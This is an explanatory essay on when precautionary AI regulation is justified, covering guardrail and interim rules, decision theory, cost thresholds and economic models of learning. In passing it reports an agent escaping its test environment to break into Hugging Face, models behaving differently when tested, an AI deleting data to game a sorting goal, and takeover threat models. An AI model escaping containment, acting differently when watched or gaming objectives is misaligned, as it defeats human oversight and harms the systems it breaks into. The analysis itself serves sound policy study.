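# When Precautionary AI Regulation Is Justified: Short-Term Harm, Catastrophic Risk and the Cost of Rules

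## What guardrail rules are and what is disputed about them

Precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) places legal limits and duties on the developers or users of AI systems before anyone knows well how much harm those systems will do. Supporters consider it ordinary prudence towards a fast-moving technology. Critics expect it to reduce the benefits of AI while adding little safety. The dispute covers both harms that already occur, such as fraud and discrimination, and events that have never happened, up to human extinction, and an argument that works for one kind often fails for the other.

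Legislators can regulate AI developers now, with little evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. In September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. By December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress was considering federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", with no consensus on which could pass.

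Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describe an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. They add that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Even if legislators vote quickly, the rules may not apply soon. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three bills on advanced AI before Congress, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

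### Guardrail rules and interim rules

A guardrail rule permits AI development or use but places legal limits or duties on it. For example, to reduce short-term harm, the European Union's AI Act requires systems that talk with people to disclose that they are not human. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is aimed at catastrophe. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

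Neither law stops anyone from building a model. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence would, so it falls outside the definition. A single bill can include both kinds of guardrail. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably access. It died in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

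An interim rule is one that legislators adopt before they understand a risk well and intend to revise, replace or end as they learn more. Some interim rules have an end date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft in Congress that would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. This provision restrains states rather than developers, but a guardrail could have the same kind of time limit. Other interim rules rely on monitoring and review. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts "predict-then-act" policy, in which planners rank threats in advance and prepare for the likely ones, with "monitor-and-adapt" policy, which Dutch flood planners and US defence planners use where they cannot rank threats with confidence.

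Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), think that interim rules largely remove the legislator's dilemma, because the dilemma assumes that a legislature can act only once. They acknowledge their proposal's main weakness, which is that rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so a rule written as interim can become permanent in practice.

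Most guardrails are ex ante rules, which impose duties before harm occurs. The usual alternative is an ex post remedy, such as liability, which applies afterward. Many ex ante rules rest on the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify action before there is scientific certainty. Decision theorists have formalized the principle in several ways. Its strong form puts the burden of proving safety on the innovator, but a legislator can support a guardrail without accepting that form. California's law, for example, requires developers to disclose their safety practices but not to prove that a model is safe.

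### How short-term and catastrophic risks differ

Short-term risk here means harm from present or imminent AI systems that is limited in scale and that people can observe and at least partly correct. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people worldwide, up to and including human extinction. Statutes set a far lower bar for "catastrophe", so they can cover events from which a country would recover. California's statute covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a similar measure of "dozens of casualties or billions of dollars".

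Besides scale, the two classes differ in reversibility. A step is irreversible if, once it proves harmful, nobody can undo it, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. A bank can refund a defrauded customer and a developer can retrain a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, though the victim may never get everything back, whereas nobody can undo extinction. A step can also become irreversible well before it causes any harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that once developers release an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone may download, they cannot recall it.

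Whether warnings will come before serious harm is more contested. Fraud and non-consensual imagery recur, so investigators can count cases and learn from them, though Bengio and colleagues still find systematic data scarce. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that warnings will come even for these dangers, because a system that misreads commands would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. This argument is good for clumsy systems but weaker for a system that behaves well only while people are watching, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often.

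Victims of short-term harm can in principle sue, but they may struggle to trace an injury to a design choice when a model developer, an application builder and a user all contributed to it. Lawyers do not yet know how well existing liability law will work in such cases. Compensation would be far harder to obtain after a global catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages and there might be no court to award them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats catastrophic or irreversible damage as the case where remedies after the fact may be inadequate.

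Both classes of harm cross borders. When a scam is run from abroad, a national regulator can still help the victims at home and learn from them. With a global catastrophe, each country's safety depends on the least careful developer anywhere, so a strict national rule may only partly protect the country's citizens, and firms may move to escape it.

Large cyberattacks are hard to classify as either short-term harm or catastrophic risk. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The damage was limited and the victims were identifiable, which makes it a short-term harm. The same skill used against power grids and hospitals could kill many people. The two classes also overlap if catastrophe builds up gradually. The philosopher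 Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as an open AI takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until they fail. If the accumulative account is right, rules against short-term harm also guard against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such erosion would threaten human existence, though they consider it extremely serious.

### The two errors and the Collingridge dilemma

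A legislator who cannot yet tell whether a technology is dangerous can go wrong in two ways.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restricts it** | False alarm: people lose benefits and gain no safety | The rule reduces harm, if it fits the danger |
| **Government allows it** | People enjoy the benefits at no cost in safety | Missed danger: the harm occurs |

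False alarms cause harm that is easy to overlook. An older essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, blames slow US approval of an ulcer drug in the 1980s for up to 15,000 deaths. It argues for "permissionless innovation", under which governments let new technology proceed and correct harms afterwards, but allows exceptions where a threat is immediate or existential. False alarms can also result from honest miscalculation. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator might dramatically overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe and so delay adoption.

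The condition in the upper right cell matters because a government can accept the drawbacks of a restriction and still suffer harm from a danger it missed. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run short of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

The standard argument against waiting until the right cell is clear comes from David Collingridge, writing in 1980. In Chesterman's (2023) summary, any effort to control new technology faces a double bind. Early on, control is possible but people know too little about the harm to justify it, and by the time they know more, control has become hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects become visible only as firms deploy a technology at scale and people arrange their work around it, and by then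 some groups have an interest in keeping it as it is.

The Collingridge dilemma has proved less severe since 1980, but it remains. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have done best where a technology was new but its way of causing harm was familiar, as with the pollutants from a new engine. Even then, they cut car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and acting that late counts as success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. Governments have done worse with newly identified causes of harm and with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. By that pattern, AI fraud and discrimination should be easier to manage than loss of control over an AI system, where a good early rule is harder to write and a late one is more dangerous. According to the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, Collingridge favoured "Intelligent Trial and Error"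 rather than strict precaution, with decentralised decisions and technologies flexible enough to change.

### Four positions

Supporters of interim guardrails argue that legislators can repeal a needless reporting duty but cannot undo a catastrophe. A modest rule therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, adds that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. Where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He concedes that a rule may still be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. Supporters must therefore show that each rule's burden is small. Early duties also help officials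 prepare for a crisis by establishing who would act and with what authority.

Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restriction is a poor first tool against catastrophe. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A restriction therefore gains little time, and to enforce it a government would have to go further, licensing models and controlling what researchers publish. Society would also be relying on a single barrier, and the damage would be greater when it failed. They would invest first in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include better software defences for hospitals and power grids, and screening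 of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI. They admit that US governments have so far done little of this, and that limits on access might help in the short run. Their argument is also weakest for disasters that would leave nobody to recover.

The two camps disagree less about light duties than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that help however AI develops. They mainly oppose government power to withhold a model from the public, on grounds of both legitimacy and cost. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle, applied consistently, would invalidate a great many existing laws.

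Under a hybrid view, legislatures would use rules for short-term harm and other tools for catastrophic risk. A legislature can observe discrimination or fraud, impose a duty to prevent it, check whether the harm falls and amend the duty if it does not. Nobody has observed the mechanism that would cause a catastrophe, so a rule written in advance might easily guard against the wrong one. Research funding, resilience and international agreements depend less on a single guess about that mechanism. But this approach would withhold ex ante rules from harms that nobody could repair afterwards, while applying them to harms that courts and agencies can already do something about.

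The reverse hybrid gives priority to catastrophic risk. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Michael Frank urged Congress to fill the gaps in existing law that bear on existential risk and to leave most other harms to agencies and courts. Laws on securities, aviation and children's privacy still apply when an algorithm is involved. He argued that even a small existential risk deserves funding, just as NASA spends $150 million a year tracking asteroids. He acknowledged weaknesses in both parts of his plan. Mature ideas for limiting extinction risk were scarce, and only 5 of 41 major US agencies had produced the AI plans that a 2019 presidential order required. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* proposes a stricter test that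 points the same way. It would reserve technology-specific rules for risks that are severe, plausible, attributable to the technology and impractical to address through technology-neutral law, and only where a rule's gains exceed its harms. Catastrophic AI risk easily meets the severity condition, but people disagree about whether it is plausible.

### What different kinds of evidence could settle

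Some of this disagreement is about values, and data cannot resolve it. Decision theory can show what a principle implies, including whether it is rational to act on a danger that nobody can quantify and what else a follower of maximin would have to give up. Economic models can show when delay is worthwhile, which depends largely on whether society learns about a risk by deploying the technology (learning by doing) or as time passes without wider deployment (learning by waiting). Models of catastrophe add a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet, and are used to estimate how much growth is worth giving up to lower that rate. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Legal and political arguments address the more practical question of whether real legislatures would write, enforce and revise the rules assumed in a model.

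Natural experiments compare firms or countries under a rule with similar ones outside it, and can estimate how much innovation was lost. They are better at measuring false alarms than missed dangers, because a catastrophe that a rule prevented leaves no data. History can show whether earlier fears proved right and whether rules meant to be temporary ended. AI laws already in force can show whether companies change their conduct and, for short-term harm, whether there are fewer victims. Tests and incidents can establish that a dangerous capability exists, and perhaps whether small failures come before large ones.

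The insurance argument often relies on probabilities from surveys and forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these numbers have no basis, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Tokson answers that forecasters can split the question into parts that do have precedents, such as AI systems that pursued the wrong goal and species that died out after a more capable one arrived.

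## Arguments from decision theory: acting without reliable probabilities

If a legislator knew how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much a rule would reduce that likelihood, the choice would be mostly arithmetic. US agencies have done this kind of arithmetic, called cost-benefit analysis, for significant regulations since 1981, as Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains. The method is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving catastrophes out of the analysis for this reason can seriously skew the result, because it treats them as impossible. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to decide without that estimate, but they have not agreed on one.

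### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Legislators can still reject a rule as too expensive, and the declaration does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

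The strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the innovator, appears in the Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists. It mentions neither cost nor a minimum severity of harm. Some advocates go further and would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use.

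*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal case for regulating AI, argues that the extinction risk could call for precaution precisely because scientists have not settled it. It then asks whether the precautionary principle requires action or merely justifies it. The Rio wording does little of either, since supporters of a rule must still show that it is worth its cost. The strong form would require developers to prove that a frontier model cannot cause a catastrophe. No developer can do that at present, so the strong form amounts to a ban.

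Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a government blocks a medical AI system until its developer proves it safe. Patients then go without diagnoses the system would have made, so the block creates a risk to health, and the government cannot prove the block safe either. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some risks. They mind losses more than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and react to vivid dangers without asking how probable they are.

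Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form because it makes firms research the dangers of their own products. This argument applies well to AI, since developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. But it is a better argument for a duty to investigate and disclose than for a prohibition. A developer can run the tests a law requires, but no amount of testing will show that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use.

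### Maximin and what it gives up

Maximin, the rule that Tokson recommends for AI, avoids the paralysis because it compares the worst outcomes of the options instead of judging each option alone. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can name the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. *Dark Speculation* considers frontier AI a harder case, because nobody can even list the relevant events. Maximin can still be applied, since it requires only a worst case, and extinction can be that case. But legislators still have to guess how extinction would happen before they can write a rule to prevent it.

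The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of maximin with a choice between two gambles. In the first you receive either $100 or a bullet, and in the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner built on John Rawls, who thought that maximin made sense under three conditions:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
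2. The chooser cares very little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that a government need not prepare for every disaster that someone can imagine.

AI arguably meets the first condition, and extinction certainly meets the third. Most of the disagreement is about the second. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety, which most people care about. If a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, the second condition holds, but then the advice to take it is trivial and doesn't depend on maximin.

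In his example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, with no known probabilities. Maximin would require a ban, which gives up the possible $2 billion. A more moderate rule would use a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with more weight on the worst case the more cautious the government wants to be. In this example, the worst case would need more than 99.5 percent of the weight for a ban to be the better choice.

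Maximin also gives poor guidance when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten or more potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic and up to 90 percent likely. If the society follows maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that will almost certainly happen. The social theorist Jon Elster applied the rule to nuclear power, and Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, which is another reason to be cautious about using maximin.

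Another common objection from economists is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects it because it assumes that the chooser knows the odds, but he concedes that pure ignorance of the odds is rare. The economists have a point when regulators know, for example, that a disaster's probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, because a strict follower of maximin would still spend any amount to remove the risk.

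In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2019) called maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but defended it for a few situations, including those with unknown probabilities. He has also discussed a narrower "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which would justify elaborate precautions only against potentially horrific risks. He considers maximin most sensible when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not impose extremely large losses. He names AI among the problems where strong protective measures are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This endorsement of precaution depends on whether waiting would be imprudent, which decision theory cannot settle.

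The narrow version still has a problem, because humanity might also die out without advanced AI, for example in a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If so, restricting AI and allowing it have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

### The error-cost threshold

Anyone willing to use a rough probability can do better than maximin. Let p be the probability that a technology is dangerous, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_md the cost of a missed danger. A government that restricts the technology has made a costly mistake only if the technology is safe, so its expected error cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If the government allows the technology, the expected error cost is p × C_md. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

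p × C_md > (1 − p) × C_fa

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_md)

If both errors are equally harmful, the government should restrict only when danger is more likely than not. If the harm from a missed danger (C_md) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (C_fa), a probability above 1 percent is enough. The burden of proof should therefore vary with the stakes. The strong precautionary principle treats C_md as infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero, while an absolute commitment to innovation treats C_fa as infinite and raises it to 100 percent. People who hold these two views have no basis for compromise, but those who accept that both harms are finite can at least debate their size.

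The damage from a false alarm also depends on the rule adopted in response. An unnecessary worldwide ban would do far more damage than an unnecessary reporting duty, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI justifies precaution without specifying the precaution.

The following comparison of catastrophic and short-term risk uses illustrative figures, not estimates for any real law. Suppose that a rule costs $100 billion and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. One percent of $10 trillion is $100 billion, so the rule breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Now suppose that a $1 billion rule guards against a 30 percent chance of $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is only $300 million, so the rule costs more than it saves even if it works perfectly. The second harm may be far more likely than the first, but only the first rule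 could be worth its cost. A $50 million rule that halved the 30 percent chance would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $150 million in expected harm.

The threshold formula agrees with the first calculation. If the rule costs $100 billion whether or not AI is dangerous, then C_fa is $100 billion and C_md is $9.9 trillion, because a government that misses the danger still saves the cost of the rule. The threshold is then exactly 1 percent, assuming the rule would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If it would work only one time in ten, the danger has to be at least 10 percent likely for the rule to be worth its cost. The legislator therefore needs to know both how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much the rule would change that likelihood. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the second.

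The break-even method sometimes works without any probabilities. Sunstein describes a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule passes because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the ranges overlap too much, as with a technology whose harms and benefits might each be anything from zero to $900 billion. Frontier AI looks more like this second case.

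### When to wait for the evidence

A regulator can also test a technology before deciding. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists first used for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, extends the threshold to this situation. Suppose that a test produces a danger score. Safe technologies score zero on average and dangerous ones score d′ (read "d-prime"), with random variation around both averages that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A large d′ means that the test separates the two kinds well. The regulator restricts anything that scores above a cut-off, and the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

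x* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) × C_fa / (p × C_md)]

When the two errors have equal expected losses, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the averages. As the loss from a missed danger grows, the cut-off falls and the regulator restricts on weaker evidence.

The table shows an illustrative case in which the technology has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

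| Quality of the test (d′) | Best cut-off | Safe technologies restricted | Dangerous technologies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (poor) | −8.2 | practically all | practically none |
| 1 (moderate) | −1.2 | 88% | 1.5% |
| 3 (good) | 0.9 | 17% | 2% |

With the poor test, no realistic score would persuade the regulator to allow the technology, so waiting for the result is pointless and the regulator should restrict at once. The weak precautionary principle is right in this case. If false alarms were the worse error, the same formula would imply allowing the technology at once. Between these extremes is a middle range where the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Better tests widen this range and spare many safe technologies from restriction, so both camps have reason to want them.

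Distrust of science has the opposite effect. If people believe that the tests provide no information, they see no reason to wait for the results, and each group acts on its own view of the costs. One group then demands that governments remove all restrictions on AI and another that they shut it down, even if the two differ only slightly about the costs.

Regulatory sandboxes fit the middle range well. In a sandbox, a firm tries a new product on real users under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. These limits reduce the harm from a missed danger while the trial improves the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports the idea with a separate economic model, in which the best policy depends only on how optimistic the regulator is about safety, widening the sandbox as optimism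 rises and narrowing it as optimism falls.

This works for an AI product with a known purpose, such as a diagnostic tool, because the regulator and the firm can list the ways it might fail and how much harm each failure would cause. It works much less well for a frontier model, because its uses are open-ended, some users will be malicious, and copies can cross borders, so nobody can estimate the harm its errors would cause. Sandboxes are therefore mainly useful against short-term harm.

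### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The error-cost threshold is calculated as if every catastrophe did the same amount of harm, but real disasters vary in size, and the largest may matter most. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, probabilities fall so quickly that analysts can safely ignore the extremes, whereas in a fat-tailed distribution they fall slowly. If a disaster ten times as deadly is only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds as much expected harm as the one before, and the total depends heavily on the very largest disasters, which nobody has observed.

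In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied the problem of fat tails to climate change. Analysts have to infer the shape of the tail from limited data, and their uncertainty about the shape makes the tail fatter still. He combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the usual formula, a dollar at consumption level c is worth c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. As consumption collapses, this value rises exponentially in the logarithm of consumption, while a fat tail's probability falls only as a power of that logarithm. The value therefore grows faster than the probability shrinks, and expected loss becomes infinite. Weitzman called this result a dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should pay almost anything today to make the future slightly safer.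 He did not recommend unlimited spending, but he thought the theorem discredited cost-benefit analyses that ignore the tail, because their answers depend on where the analyst cuts it off.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. The second condition implies that society would pay any price to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. Governments spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids, for example. Nordhaus also argued that people would learn about a climate disaster as it developed and could change course.

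Nordhaus is right about infinity, because any finite limit on the loss makes the expected loss finite too. His point about changing course applies to AI harms that build up over years, but not to a sudden loss of control. Losses from AI may also be fat-tailed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure can spread quickly into other safety-critical systems, and concludes that precaution can sometimes pass a cost-benefit test for that reason. But nobody has the data to measure the tail for AI. Weitzman's argument is a reason not to plan only for the most likely outcome, but legislators cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

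### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to AI extinction estimates because forecasters lack both similar past events and a precise model. They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can work out how often a huge one should strike. Forecasters have no comparable physics for AI, so they rely on judgment, and experts' estimates of AI extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 or more.

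A good track record does not help much either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which one is better. Someone who wildly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore score very well on ordinary questions. This is their most original argument, and it is hard to answer. But it shows only that exaggeration would go undetected. To show that it occurs, they rely on the plausible but weaker claim that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

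Tokson replies that this demands too much, since regulators have long acted without exact numbers, including on genetic modification. He would estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to it, using precedents to estimate each one. He cites an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete the data because that was quickest, as a precedent for AI pursuing the wrong goal. His precedent for the fate of a less capable species is that extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. He concedes that the risks of AI are more uncertain than those of climate change or pandemics.

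Splitting the question makes the reasoning easier to check, but it does not make the answer much more precise. For example, one forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that developers build AI more capable than humans, a 40 percent chance that it then pursues the wrong goals, and a 30 percent chance that this ends in extinction. Multiplying these gives a 9.6 percent chance of extinction. Another forecaster might say 30, 10 and 10 percent, which gives 0.3 percent. Tokson's precedents do not show which forecaster is right.

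How much this matters depends on what the rule costs. In the example of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the two forecasters disagree about the $100 billion rule because it has to remove a full percentage point of risk, and the optimist thinks the total risk is smaller than that. Both would reject a $2 trillion rule, which would need to remove 20 points, but would accept a $1 billion reporting duty if they thought it would remove one thirtieth of the danger. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates cannot justify costly restrictions, and Tokson is right that a government can act without precise estimates if it chooses cheap measures that have some prospect of working.

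Narayanan and Kapoor can also appeal to their principle of legitimate government, under which whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify their probability estimates. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle and is open to a similar objection, since a government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk they never accepted. One reader of the essay on Normal Tech went further and asked why the policies it recommends, which help even if the risk is negligible, should not also have to help if the risk is high.

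In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws another conclusion from uncertainty, favouring rules for specific uses and redress for harm when it occurs. This approach suits harms such as fraud or a faulty diagnosis better than a global catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging and rules that backfire

Critics of catastrophe arguments often cite "Pascal's mugging". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same flaw in arguments that give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would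 prevent all future lives. Preventing extinction would then take priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction was.

The objection is sound against arguments with unlimited stakes. It has less force when the risk is 1 percent, which is all the $10 trillion example requires, because people routinely buy insurance against risks of that size. But the stakes can grow quickly. If an analyst values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use in safety rules, extinction costs $80,000 trillion, and the $100 billion rule breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by little more than one in a million. Nobody can tell whether a law has an effect that small, or even whether it lowers the probability rather than raising it. A tiny chance that AI would save humanity would also count just as heavily against the rule.

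Precautions have backfired before. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes that spared the ozone layer but warmed the planet, and some proved toxic in animal tests. An AI rule might similarly delay defences against pandemics or cyberattacks, or push development towards less careful developers. In the illustrative example, suppose the $100 billion rule removes one percentage point of risk but adds 0.4 points by another route. The net reduction of 0.6 points is worth $60 billion, so the rule is no longer worth its cost. If it added more than one point, it would make catastrophe more likely.

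Narayanan and Kapoor go further and assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The same reader objected that this confidence is hard to reconcile with their scepticism about forecasts. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how anyone can know that restrictions raise it. Tokson's argument has a similar gap. He defends regulation on the condition that it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but his precedents concern the danger of AI, not the effect of any law.

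A government that cannot tell whether a restriction would help or backfire can still take some steps that do not depend on the answer. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a proposal that governments aggressively build institutional capacity now, while they remain deeply uncertain about what advanced AI will do. Expert staff and good tests cost money, but they take no product off the market and would improve the estimates used to decide on a later restriction.

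## Economic models of learning: restrict early or deploy and watch

Economists have modelled how the prospect of learning more about a danger should affect when governments regulate. A government has a reason to hold a new technology back until it knows more if evidence will arrive over time, but the restriction also delays learning when evidence comes only from use. Economists who model AI regulation reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how evidence arrives and whether society can undo a step that turns out badly.

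### Option value

The idea that waiting has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Suppose a dam will bring either a net gain of $100 million or a net loss of $80 million, with equal odds, and engineers will know which in a year. Building now is worth $10 million on average. Waiting is worth $50 million, because the government then builds only in the good case. The $40 million difference is the option value of waiting, which economists also call quasi-option value. Even a government with no dislike of risk should wait, unless a year's delay costs more than that.

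The OECD credits the idea of option value to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry, who published in the same year. It points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A firm that has built a compliance system cannot recover the money if legislators repeal the rule, so option value is sometimes a reason to delay regulation.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumed that information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. Economists who study AI now disagree about the same assumption.

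### Acemoglu and Lensman: the case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information arrives over time. In their model, each of many sectors can use either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster occurs at a random date, and from then on the technology does damage worth at least as much as its output in every sector that uses it. Only some sectors can then switch back. Their example of one that cannot is secondary education, where schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

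Society starts with a probability p₀ that the flaw exists and lowers it for every year without a disaster. If λ is the yearly hazard rate of a disaster, given that the flaw exists, Bayes' rule gives the probability after t quiet years:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

With λ = 0.05, a starting probability of 20 percent falls to about 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster this year. That loss is the chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times everything the sector would then lose in the future. Sectors where the technology could do more damage should therefore adopt it later.

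Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an old technology that grows at 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. They set the starting probability at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuse as well. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The earlier dates in the table come from putting their figures into their adoption condition.

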